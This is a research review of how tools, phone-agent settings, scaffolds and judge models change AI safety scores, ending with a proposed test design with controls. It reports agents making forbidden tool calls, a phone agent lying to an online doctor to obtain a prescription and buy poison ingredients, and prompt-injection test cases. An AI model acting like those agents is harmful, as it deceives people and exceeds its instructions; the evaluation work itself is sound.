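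Cartagena and Teixeira also separate out runs with no tool calls, because including them makes the comparison between models misleading. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but it made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

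### Adding a safety instruction

Both benchmarks tested a system prompt that reminds the model about safety. The GAP benchmark's prompt instructed the model to check that each action is authorized and to explain any refusal instead of calling a tool. The share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2, from 80% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 21% to 38% for DeepSeek V3.2. Yet 219 GAP cases remained across the six models, about 5% of the runs with this prompt.

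Safety wording also lowered conditioned divergence in all five models that Gupta and colleagues tested. It fell from 25% to 3% in Gemma-3-27B, but only from 25% to 23% in Mistral-7B. A safety instruction is easy to add, so it makes sense to include one, but developers should measure how much it helps their own model. They should also check how many permitted tasks the model still completes, since an instruction to avoid sensitive data could easily stop a nurse from opening the right patient's record.

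Blocking forbidden tool calls can limit the damage even if the model still attempts them. When Cartagena and Teixeira added software that blocked these calls, the models attempted them about as often as before, but the share of runs that revealed personal data in the text fell by 6 to 31 percentage points with the neutral prompt.

### Restoring the refusal signal

To look for an internal cause, Gupta and colleagues also measured how far each hidden state lay along what they call a refusal direction. This signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models, and lower values predicted unsafe calls in all five (AUC 0.76 to 0.86). They then reset the signal in each tool run to its value for the matching chat request.

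This stopped 24% of unsafe calls in Qwen3-14B, 20% in Mistral-7B, 34% in Command R7B and 13% in Llama-3.1-70B. It stopped 90% in Gemma-3-27B, but out of only about 40 unsafe calls. In most of the stopped cases, the model made no call at all rather than a safer one. In Gemma, missing calls accounted for 87 of the 90 percentage points. Of the calls the five models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

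Strengthening a general refusal signal makes a model more likely to decline a request, which for an agent often means not using its tools. But the signal's strength is a single number, which doesn't specify a safer tool call. If a user asks for a wire transfer without the required approval, for example, a safer action might be to request the approval first.

For a harmful request, making no tool call may be the right result. But strengthening the signal for every request can also suppress harmless tool use. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, strengthening it enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of calls on harmless requests. A smaller increase in Mistral-7B reduced unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without affecting harmless tool use.

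The evidence also does not fully support the name "refusal direction". Gupta and colleagues built it from harmful and harmless requests, which makes it very similar to what Rodríguez and colleagues call a harm direction. Removing it from Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-27B raised refusals in chat instead of lowering them. Rodríguez and colleagues also found that a tool prompt moves hidden states about as far along random directions as along the harm direction, so the weaker signal may partly reflect the change of prompt. In both studies, the internal response to harm differed when tools were present, but neither study isolated a single mechanism that developers could turn back on.

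### Why an image-tool call had the opposite effect

These results seem to conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found lower attack success rates after an image-tool task. Both sets of results include Gemma-3-27B. Its attack success rate fell by 19 points after the image-tool task, but when it had finance, healthcare, education or legal tools, it made unsafe tool calls for 13% of the requests it had refused in chat.

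In the image-tool experiment, the tool call was harmless, unrelated to the harmful question and finished before that question was asked, and the judge scored only text. In the AgentHarm experiment, the tool could send the harmful email itself, the model had not yet called it, and the program scored that call. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, since a model could become more careful about the text it writes but less careful about its tool calls.

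It is less clear which of these differences matters most. Takehi and colleagues found a small rise in failures when models could use image tools on the harmful picture. Those tools could not carry out the harm, so even harmless tools may weaken refusals. However, the instructions also differed, which may explain some or all of the rise.

One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would give one vision-language model a set of harmful requests that it could either answer in words or carry out, such as writing and sending a threatening message to the person in a photograph. Half the conversations would start with a completed, harmless image-tool task. When the harmful request came, the model would have no tools, a cropping tool, or a simulated tool that could carry out the request. The researchers would score the text and the tool calls in every run. With 202 requests, the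 six combinations would take 1,212 runs, plus repeats.

If a finished tool call makes a model more cautious, the harmless task should reduce both unsafe text and unsafe calls, even when the dangerous tool is available. If the added caution affects only what the model writes, its text should become safer but its calls should not. If the danger comes from having a tool that can carry out the harmful request, the dangerous tool should make a large difference and the cropping tool little. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published this comparison. Tian and colleagues warn against treating their result as a general endorsement of tools.

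### Phone agents that work from screenshots

The experiments on tool exposure, GAP and conditioned divergence all used text inputs, but an agent that operates a phone or computer receives screenshots and responds with taps, clicks and typing. Cartagena and Teixeira describe an early test by Kumar and colleagues in which a browser agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, although the model refused the same requests in chat. People had rewritten the prompts for the agent, so the wording may have contributed to the difference.

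In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave phone agents plain harmful instructions, with no jailbreak wording, for 27 commercial apps. At each step the model received the request, the current screenshot and its recent actions. The team ran 50 tasks on real phones, where a person approved every step and blocked the final harmful action, such as pressing "send". A task counted as completed if the agent would have done the harm without that block.

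The table shows percentages for six of the models. For the first column, the researchers asked whether each of 144 tasks was harmful. The second column is based on the agent's first action in 1,381 tasks, and the last two are based on the 50 tasks run on phones.

| Model | Recognizes harm when asked | Refuses at first step | Refuses on phone | Completes on phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 96.5 | 37.9 | 76 | 6 |
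| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 4.4 | 14 | 86 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 82.6 | 7.5 | 20 | 78 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 93.1 | 2.2 | – | – |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 68.8 | 0.0 | 0 | 78 |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 60.4 | 0.0 | 0 | 96 |

Most of the agents could recognize far more harmful tasks than they refused. Qwen3.5-Plus identified 93% of harmful tasks when asked but refused only 2% at the first step. GPT-5.4 was much safer than the others on a real phone, partly because it sometimes refused after starting a task. A test of only the first action would have missed many of its refusals.

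Most of the agents were worse at refusing covertly harmful requests than openly abusive ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2% of harassment tasks at the first step but only 1.4% of fraud tasks, which often consist of ordinary actions such as sending a message. In a separate case study, Claude Opus 4.8 was asked to buy ingredients for a toxic substance. When one item needed a prescription, the agent invented a diagnosis, obtained the prescription from an online doctor and completed the order. This single case doesn't establish a failure rate, but it shows that an agent can go well beyond its instructions to finish a harmful task.

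The low refusal rates partly reflect a broad definition of misuse. Sun and colleagues count a task as misuse if its outcome would break one of the regulations they selected. About 12% of their original examples fall under "social polarization", which includes showing off wealth and arguing against marriage. Many developers would let an agent post such things, so the results by category are more useful than the overall rate.

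Sun and colleagues also found that, in two of the agents, neurons associated with harmful requests were less active when the agent carried out a task than when it judged whether the task was harmful. This fits the idea that models can recognize harm but don't use that recognition when they act. But the judging prompt contains the word "harmful", which could activate these neurons by itself. Measuring the same neurons while the models judge harmless tasks would show how much of the difference comes from the question.

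Their results also can't show how much tools lower refusals in models that take images. That would require asking the models for the same harmful help in text, without the phone controls, and comparing refusals. Asking a model whether a task is harmful doesn't test whether it would refuse to help.

Other tests of computer-use agents focus on less obvious harm. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) uses instructions that look benign. All the agents that work directly from the screen, except those based on Claude, went ahead with every task in at least one of three attempts. *SEAM* (2026) covers everyday hazards, such as allergies and drug interactions, that an agent can notice only by combining two harmless-looking facts. Agents may fail these tests because they miss the danger, so the failure rates don't measure how often they would refuse an openly harmful request.

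*Just Do It!?* (2025) gives examples closer to the results for phone agents. GPT-4.1 focused on where to click even when threatening content was plainly visible, a pattern the researchers call "execution-first bias". In another case, o4-mini wrote that a file permission was insecure but applied it anyway.

A simple defense is to check the request before passing it to the agent as a task. Sun and colleagues used a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to classify requests as harmful or harmless from their text alone. It flagged all 144 misuse tasks, but also 11% of the harmless ones. Another defense, asking the agent to review its own output, raised Seed-2.0-Pro's refusals from 8% to 95% but made each task take about 2.7 times as long.

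For open models, the researchers also increased the activity of the safety neurons just before the first action. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B's refusals rose from 0% to 62.5%, while its success on ordinary phone tasks fell only from 61.2% to 59.7%. These results are not directly comparable with the steering results of Gupta and colleagues, which look far worse, because the harmless tests were different. Gupta and colleagues used harmless requests from the same sensitive fields as the harmful ones, whereas Sun and colleagues used a general set of phone tasks. An agent could do well on the general tasks and still refuse to send a legitimate payment or order a prescribed medicine.

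## How test format and agent software change a safety score

Agent software can change a safety score even when none of its tools can do harm. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave six models the same questions directly and through three common scaffolds. Two barely changed the average score. The third lowered it by 7.3 percentage points, partly because it left the answer options out of the model calls that worked on multiple-choice questions.

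The study used only text. It tested DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro, and analyzed 60,112 scored answers. Gringras registered the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting the data, which is still rare in AI safety research.

### Four benchmarks and three scaffolds

The four benchmarks use different definitions of "safe". BBQ tests for social bias by asking about people in a short passage, and sometimes the correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A sycophancy test checks whether a model sides with an opinion the user has expressed. These three are multiple-choice, so a program can read the chosen letter. The fourth, XSTest/OR-Bench, mixes 375 safe prompts, many of which sound risky, with 125 unsafe ones. A judge model decides whether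 the tested model refused the right ones.

The ReAct scaffold has the model alternate between written reasoning and tool calls. The only tools here are a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt. The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticize a draft answer, which the first copy may revise once. The map-reduce scaffold has the model split a question into sub-questions, answer each one in a separate "worker" call, and combine the answers in a final "reducer" call.

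| Set-up | Safe answers (%) | Change from direct calls (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calls | 75.9 | – | – |
| ReAct | 75.1 | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0 | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6 | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 |

Gringras had decided in advance to treat an average change as negligible if it was clearly within 2 points of zero, and ReAct and multi-agent both met this standard. For map-reduce, Gringras borrows a measure from medicine, the number needed to harm:

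$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{|p_{\text{scaffold}} - p_{\text{direct}}|} = \frac{1}{0.073} \approx 14$$

Map-reduce produces about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions than asking the questions directly. This figure applies only to this mix of benchmarks. Map-reduce adds about one unsafe answer for every 5 questions on TruthfulQA and every 12 on BBQ, but it raised the safety score on XSTest/OR-Bench. Unsafe answers here also include repeating a misconception about history or agreeing with a user's politics.

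The multi-agent scaffold's average effect is small because larger changes on individual benchmarks mostly cancel out. The scaffold lowered the BBQ score by 7.6 points but raised TruthfulQA by 4.1 and sycophancy resistance by 2.1. On BBQ questions where the passage gives the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic's instructions are to look for bias, which probably made the models too ready to answer that the passage doesn't settle the question. In a follow-up with 300 BBQ questions, strongly worded bias checks raised the share of such "unknown" answers on questions with a definite answer from 9.4% to 31.6%.

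### How splitting a question loses the options

Suppose a passage says that a nurse and a plumber were waiting for a bus, and the question asks which of them was late for work. The options are the nurse, the plumber and "cannot be determined", and the last is correct. With a direct call, the model receives all three options.

With map-reduce, the first call might split this into "What does the passage say about each person?" and "Which of them is more likely to be late?" The worker that receives the second sub-question doesn't have the option "cannot be determined", so it may well guess. The reducer receives the original question and all its options, along with the worker's guess, which looks like a finding.

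Gringras recorded the input to each call in 150 map-reduce runs. Answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting call and 75 of the 150 inputs to the reducer, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the workers.

To test whether this loss mattered, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. The table shows the number of safe answers out of 200.

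| Model | Direct calls | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Across the five models, map-reduce lost 173 safe answers, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, or 60%. The share recovered ranged from 91% for Opus 4.6 to none for Llama 4. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so that instruction may account for some of the recovery.

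Extra reasoning doesn't explain the drop. When Gringras asked five models to reason step by step with the options in view, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points on the same questions. A small comparison also points to lost context as the cause. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek's score fell 28 points with this map-reduce scaffold but only 4 with a version from LangChain, a popular agent toolkit, that also gives the workers the original question.

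A scaffold could lose an image in the same way, although Gringras did not test this. If a scaffold passed its workers only the text of an MM-SafetyBench question, they might receive a question about how to make "this product" without the picture that shows what it is. Their answers would probably be harmless, and the pipeline would get a low ASR because the harmful part of the request was missing.

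### Opposite effects on the same questions

On the sycophancy test, map-reduce seems to have no effect on average. The table shows the percentage of the time each model chose the answer that went against the user's opinion.

| Model | Direct calls | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
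| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

With about 500 questions per model, chance alone is unlikely to produce the two large changes. Treating the set-ups as independent samples gives intervals of roughly −23 to −11 points for Opus 4.6 and +14 to +24 for Llama 4. A developer who relied on the average change of +0.4 points would badly misjudge either model.

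Llama 4 could have gained without becoming more independent. The test counts any disagreement with the user as safe, so a model that ignored the user and picked one of two options at random would score about 50%. A model with a very low score could therefore improve by losing track of the user's opinion.

Gringras found some support for this explanation in the sub-questions. When Llama 4's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, it went against the user 12.4% of the time, compared with 35.8% when they didn't. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 18.7% and 46.0%. Opus 4.6 kept these details in half of its sets of sub-questions, and Llama 4 in a quarter. This is only a correlation, since the questions that prompted such details may have differed in other ways, and the reducer always received the user's opinion.

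### Why the scaffold's share of variance is so small

According to Gringras, the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variance in whether an answer was safe, and the choice of scaffold explains only 0.5%. A rough calculation shows why the scaffold figure would be small even if scaffolds had a serious effect, so it is not good evidence that they hardly matter.

Each answer counts as 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't. The average score over the four set-ups is about 73.7%, so the variance of a single answer is 0.737 × 0.263 ≈ 0.194. The variance between the four set-ups' average scores (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) is about 0.00086. The lowest-scoring set-up gives about one more unsafe answer in every 14 questions than the highest-scoring one, but differences between set-ups account for only about 0.4% of the variance (0.00086 / 0.194), close to the published share.

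Opposite effects also cancel out in this calculation. If a scaffold raised one model's score by 20 points and lowered another's by 20, its average share would be zero. The benchmark's share is large mainly because models scored 90.8% on BBQ and 33.8% on sycophancy with direct calls, a gap that reflects the tests more than any deployment decision. Individual scores can still vary widely by scaffold. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst scaffolds were 47.5 points apart.

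### Multiple choice and open answers

Gringras tested response format separately because of the lost options. Five models answered 220 questions twice, once with options and once in their own words. Gringras fixed the design of this experiment before collecting the data but did not preregister it. The table shows the percentage of safe or correct answers for four of the five question sets. MMLU, a general knowledge test, is included for comparison.

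| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| MMLU | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

The test format changed which model scored best. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 42.1% with multiple choice, but Opus 4.6 led by 75.0% to 60.0% with open answers.

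These gaps reflect changes in both question format and scoring method, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones. A lenient judge could explain some of the higher open-ended scores. The lower open-ended score on MMLU suggests that the judge wasn't always lenient, but each benchmark had its own scoring rules, and no human rescored the open-ended answers.

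The BBQ result also complicates the explanation for map-reduce. Models gave safe open answers 99.2% of the time, so removing the options doesn't in itself make them biased. But map-reduce raised DeepSeek's rate of biased choices on ambiguous BBQ questions from 2.7% to 28.9%. One likely reason is that each map-reduce worker received only a fragment of the question, and the reducer then had to turn the workers' answers into a letter. In the format experiment, every call received the whole question.

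Test format also changes the safety scores of vision-language models. For EviSafe, Li and Liu asked 11 models for an ordinary reply to an image and a question, and separately for a structured report on whether the request was safe. Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision made the right safety decision in 31.0% of its replies and 51.1% of its reports. LLaVA-OneVision did better in its replies (27.6%) than in its reports (15.2%). The same judge scored both formats, so the scorer can't explain these differences. But for the report, models were told to give a diagnosis and not to answer the user, so it measures whether a model recognizes a risk rather than how it responds to one.

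### Scoring rules that create findings

An earlier version of *Safety Under Scaffolding* used a keyword classifier to detect refusals, contrary to the registered plan. When Gringras rescored the answers with a judge model, four of the five exploratory findings changed. DeepSeek had seemed to become 14.2 points softer on borderline prompts, but rescoring showed a change of 3.6 points in the opposite direction. The apparent rate of information leaks in the scaffolds' intermediate calls fell from 39.3% to 4.4%. Only the finding that map-reduce reduced over-refusal stayed about the same, with the reduction changing from 15.3 points to 13.7.

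Scoring multiple-choice answers can also go wrong. In a side test of commercial agent toolkits, the scoring program looked for a capital letter and sometimes took the pronoun "I" in "I can determine that..." as the model's choice. Two toolkits' scores differed by 48 points until Gringras fixed the program, which reduced the gap to 15. In another case, the software left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts, so the models seemed never to choose "unknown", which looked like severe bias. Gringras found both errors by reading the raw prompts and answers. A larger sample would not have revealed either.

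The safety score also depends on how unreadable answers are counted. With map-reduce, 5.7% of Opus 4.6's multiple-choice answers had no recognizable letter. Its safety score drops 14.7 points if these answers are counted as unsafe and 10.7 points if they are left out.

### How far the scaffold results apply

Only the 125 unsafe prompts in XSTest/OR-Bench test whether models help with harmful requests. The rest of the study measures bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal. With map-reduce, Llama 4's refusals of unsafe prompts fell from 94.4% to 83.2%, and GPT-5.2's refusals of safe prompts fell from 57.1% to 37.1%. Because three-quarters of the prompts are safe, a scaffold that makes models refuse fewer prompts of both kinds can raise the combined score while making them easier to misuse.

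The scaffolds were also basic. ReAct had no web search or other outside tools, and only about a quarter of its runs included a tool call. Its near-zero average is therefore weak evidence about agents that can send email or move money, and it doesn't conflict with the lower refusal rates that Rodríguez and colleagues found when they gave models such tools.

Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, which is a conflict of interest. Without Opus 4.6, the map-reduce drop shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear, and the small ReAct and multi-agent effects are no longer statistically significant. Opus 4.6 had the largest overall drop under map-reduce, so the software didn't obviously favor it. Someone else would have to rebuild the software with a different model to detect subtler advantages, such as prompts that happen to suit Opus 4.6.

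### Judges that miss unsafe answers

Most tests of harmful answers have no multiple-choice letter to score, so the ASR depends on a judge model. Researchers often check a judge by how often it agrees with people, but a judge with high agreement can still have a consistent bias. *Reading Scene States* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's labels for 50 answers from a vision-language model with the majority vote of three people. They agreed on 92% of the answers, but the ASR was 72% according to the judge and 80% according to the people. In all four disagreements, the judge counted an attack as a failure when the people had counted it as a success.

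Agreement can also look good simply because most answers are safe. Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, therefore measured recall, the share of unsafe answers that a judge catches, and precision, the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Together these show how far the judge's rate is from the true one:

$$\frac{\text{measured ASR}}{\text{true ASR}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

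Noe and colleagues tested two judges on 400 answers from five models, with and without the image and a human-written reference answer. Human annotators rated about 11% of the answers unsafe. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to that rate. All numbers are percentages.

| Judge | Image | Reference answer | Recall | Precision | Implied unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
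| Gemini 3 Flash | No | No | 28 | 45 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | No | 32 | 58 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | Yes | 51 | 44 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | Yes | 48 | 56 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | No | No | 24 | 37 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | 34 | 45 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | No | Yes | 60 | 32 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | 70 | 30 | 25 |

Without a reference answer, both judges missed at least 66% of the unsafe answers. Including the image helped somewhat, but including a reference answer raised recall much more. The same 400 answers could be rated 6% or 25% unsafe, depending on the judge and what it received. With a reference and no image, Gemini came very close to the true rate because its misses and false alarms nearly canceled out, even though more than half of its "unsafe" labels were wrong.

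When given a reference answer, GPT-4o wrongly marked down safe but very short replies, such as a plain "no", because they differed from the detailed reference. A pipeline that shortens refusals could therefore look less safe without producing more harmful answers.

Noe and colleagues also report that GPT-4o favored its own family, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o rated GPT-5's answers 0.85 points higher than people did, but it also rated another model's answers 0.71 points higher.

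### How judge error distorts a comparison

Suppose a judge flags a share $r$ of unsafe answers and a share $f$ of safe ones, and that both shares are the same in two pipelines. If the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the measured difference is

$$\text{ASR}_1 - \text{ASR}_2 = (r - f)(p_1 - p_2)$$

The measured gap then has the right direction, provided $r$ is larger than $f$, but is smaller than the true gap. In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, for example, Tan, Hu and Lee (2026) had people label 2,869 answers from a test that hides harmful requests in short comics. The majority vote of several automatic judges missed 42.2% of the harmful answers and flagged 23.4% of the harmless ones. With those error rates, $r - f$ is 0.578 − 0.234 = 0.344, so a true gap of 20 points would appear as about 7.

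If the judge's error rates differ between pipelines, their safety scores can differ even when the pipelines are equally safe. The judges that Tan and colleagues tested were least reliable on answers about sensitive but harmless subjects. So a pipeline that led a model to discuss a sensitive topic at length instead of declining could get a higher ASR even if every answer was harmless.

Some judges overcount harmful answers and others undercount them, so no single correction would work for every study. In the MUSE tests, Wang and colleagues' judge caught 94% of fully compliant answers but applied that label too often. Text-only studies have found larger differences. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), a dedicated safety classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers in a set of 596, while three chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%. In *MultiBreak*, the ASRs from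 two newer judges differed by about 30% for two of the models tested.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes from 6,642 human labels that judges are only slightly more accurate than chance on answers to adversarial attacks. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary tests. The sample contained only answers that another judge had already labeled harmful, so it left out most easy refusals, which judges usually label correctly.

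The same study found that false alarms most inflate the measured success rates of attacks that make many attempts, because one wrongly flagged answer makes the whole attack count as a success. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers and its errors were independent, an attacker who made ten attempts and never got a harmful answer would still appear to succeed about 40% of the time.

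## How to test each pipeline separately

An assistant might answer questions about users' photos, hold conversations, crop images and send email. If its developer ran MM-SafetyBench only in direct response before release, the resulting attack success rate would cover only the first of these four abilities. A better test sends the same requests through every pipeline and compares each pipeline with a control, a version that is identical except for the feature under test.

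### Six pipelines and their controls

| Pipeline | Control | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Direct response | None (this is the baseline) | – |
| Conversation that leads up to the request | Unrelated exchange of the same length | Content of the earlier turns |
| Photo that the app has shrunk | Original photo | Detail that resizing removes or reveals |
| Crop of the photo | Blank returned image; crop tool visible but unused | Information in the crop; the act of calling the tool |
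| Email tool visible, answer requested in text | No tool | Tool exposure |
| Email tool visible, model told to send | Email tool visible, answer requested in text | The instruction to act |

The unrelated exchange should have the same number of tokens and images as the one it replaces, since either number can affect refusals. The assistant's earlier replies should come from the model under test, not from a script.

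For the blank-image control, the developer records the model's crop request in a normal run, then replays the run with a white image of the same size in place of the crop. If unsafe answers are just as common, the information in the crop probably isn't the cause. Another control returns the whole photo unchanged, which adds an image to the context but no new detail.

The "visible but unused" control is easy to get wrong because the model normally chooses whether to crop. Suppose it crops only photos with small lettering, and those photos also come with the most harmful requests. Comparing runs that used the tool with runs that didn't would then mostly compare two kinds of photo. The developer should assign each run to a pipeline in advance and block tool calls in the control runs. The analysis should include every run assigned to the crop pipeline, even if the model never cropped anything.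 Medical trials similarly keep patients in their assigned group when they stop taking their pills.

The email test needs one more control, a harmless tool such as a unit converter, with a description about as long as the email tool's. If the converter weakens refusals as much as the email tool does, the cause is probably having any tool available. If only the email tool weakens refusals, the model is probably reacting to being able to carry out the request.

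For the resizing test, the original photo has to fit within the model provider's size limits. Otherwise the provider will shrink it, and the model may receive nearly the same picture in both cases. A photo of 1000 × 1000 pixels is within the limits of even the older Claude models, so the developer could compare it with a 500 × 500 copy.

### Harmful requests and their harmless twins

Each request has to make sense in all six pipelines, so it should depend on a photo and work both as a question and as an email. The photo might show a business card. The harmful request is to write to the person on the card, posing as their bank, and ask for their password. The matching harmless request is to write to the same person and warn them about emails from people posing as their bank. The email version of each request only adds "and send it".

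The twins should look sensitive, because even a model that refuses too much will usually answer a question about a sunset. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) has a good definition of such requests in its "borderline" grade, which sits between safe and unsafe. A borderline request touches on a harmful subject, often for educational reasons, but has no malicious aim, and the model should help with it. The benchmark has 2,186 safe, 3,312 borderline and 2,689 unsafe pairs of a real photograph and a text, each labelled by three people.

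Testing borderline requests alongside unsafe ones can show whether a reduction in unnecessary refusals also makes the model less safe. When Palaskar and colleagues changed the framing of the instructions to Gemini 1.5, its refusals of borderline requests fell from 62.4% to 10.4%, but its refusals of unsafe requests also fell, from 90.8% to 53.9%. On the signal-detection measures from the blank-picture experiment, the separation rose from about 1.0 to 1.4 while the criterion rose from −0.8 to 0.6. The model got somewhat better at telling the two classes apart, but most of the change was a general drop in refusals. A test with only one class of request would have shown either the improvement or the loss of safety, but not both.

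VLSU also labels the image, the text and the combination separately. This gives 27 possible patterns, of which 17 occur in practice. In the hardest pattern, a safe image and safe text are unsafe together, such as a rooftop photo with the words "I've always wondered what falling feels like". The models classified about 90% of requests correctly when the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe, but only 20% to 55% in the hardest pattern.

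This pattern creates a problem for the crop and resizing tests. If a crop cuts the roof edge out of the photo, the remaining picture and text may look harmless to a judge, and the pipeline will seem safer only because the crop removed the evidence of danger. The label should therefore always come from the original photo and the full request. The developer should also prompt the model, in a separate run, to describe the processed picture. If the description shows that the model didn't detect the rooftop, a cheerful answer is a failure of perception, which needs a different fix from a failure to refuse.

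### Text, calls and completed emails

Every run can fail in several ways, so the developer should score them separately:

- **Final text:** whether the reply would help someone do harm.
- **Intermediate steps:** whether harmful content appears in drafts, visible reasoning or the arguments of a tool call.
- **Attempted calls:** whether the model tried to send a harmful email.
- **Completed actions:** whether the email would have reached its recipient.
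- **Over-refusal:** whether the model declined the harmless twin, or agreed to it and then failed to send the email.

The email tool should be a simulation that accepts and records each message without delivering it. Attempted calls are more informative about the model, and completed actions about the product. If a harmful email fails because the model mistyped the address, only luck prevented the harm. If it fails because the app requires the user's confirmation, the product has a real safeguard against planted instructions, but a much weaker one against a user who wants the harm.

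Counting tool calls, as in the AgentHarm experiment, isn't enough to score the emails, because a correct run on the harmless twin calls the same tool. A judge has to read the message. The developer can extract the body of the email and give it to the judge in the same format as a chat answer, with the same scoring rules and no indication of which pipeline produced it, to avoid differences that come only from the scoring.

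People should then check a random sample of the judge's labels from every pipeline, including answers it called safe. When OpenAI manually examined GPT-5.2's failures on an image test about self-harm, it found false positives caused by the grader, according to the model's system card. Checking only the failures can reveal false positives, but not unsafe answers that the grader missed.

Prompt injection needs its own small set of requests because the user is honest and the attack is in the photo. The photo could contain an instruction in small text to forward the conversation to a stranger. The assistant fails if it sends an email to an address the user never gave. Some photos should also contain helpful text, such as a notice that an office has moved, to detect models that ignore all text.

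### An invented set of results

The table shows invented figures for what the developer might find. They are percentages of 630 harmful requests, except in the last column, which gives the percentage of 630 harmless twins that the model refused.

| Pipeline (invented data) | Unsafe text | Harmful email attempted | Harmful email completed | Any failure | Harmless twins refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
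| Direct response | 8 | – | – | 8 | 9 |
| Conversation that leads up | 11 | – | – | 11 | 8 |
| Shrunken photo | 7 | – | – | 7 | 10 |
| Crop | 6 | – | – | 6 | 13 |
| Email visible, text requested | 8 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Email visible, told to send | 4 | 41 | 37 | 42 | 5 |
| Average | 7.3 | – | – | 13.8 | 9.0 |

If the developer scored only text, the average failure rate would be 7.3%, and the most dangerous pipeline would look like the safest, because a model that sends a harmful email may write only "Done" as its final text. Counting every kind of failure raises the average to 13.8%, but this still doesn't describe any of the pipelines, since five fail at most 11% of the time and the sixth fails 42% of the time.

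Cropping seems to lower unsafe answers from 8% to 6%, but it also raises refusals of harmless twins from 9% to 13%, so the model may simply have become more reluctant to answer.

The developer can also follow individual requests across rows. For example, conditioned divergence would show how many of the requests the model refused in text led to a harmful email when the model was told to send one.

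### How many requests the test needs

Small differences between pipelines take more requests to detect than most of the experiments in earlier sections used. Suppose the true rates are 36% and 31%, and the developer wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each pipeline gets its own separate requests, the number needed in each is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.444}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}400$$

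or 2,800 requests in all. Matched requests are much more efficient because only those with a different outcome in the two pipelines carry information about the difference. If a share $\psi$ of requests change outcome and the true difference is $\delta$, the number needed is

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

With $\psi$ = 0.20 and $\delta$ = 0.05, this gives about 630 requests, each of which goes through both pipelines. The number rises with $\psi$, from about 310 if only 10% of requests change outcome to about 1,250 if 40% do. If the outcomes in the two pipelines were unrelated, about 45% would change, and the number would return to 1,400. A pilot with 100 requests gives a rough idea of $\psi$ before the full test.

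By the same formulas, the image-tool experiment by Tian and colleagues, which used 202 requests, could reliably detect a drop of about 13 percentage points from 36% with separate samples. With matched requests, it could reliably detect a drop of about 9 points if the outcome changed for 20% of them.

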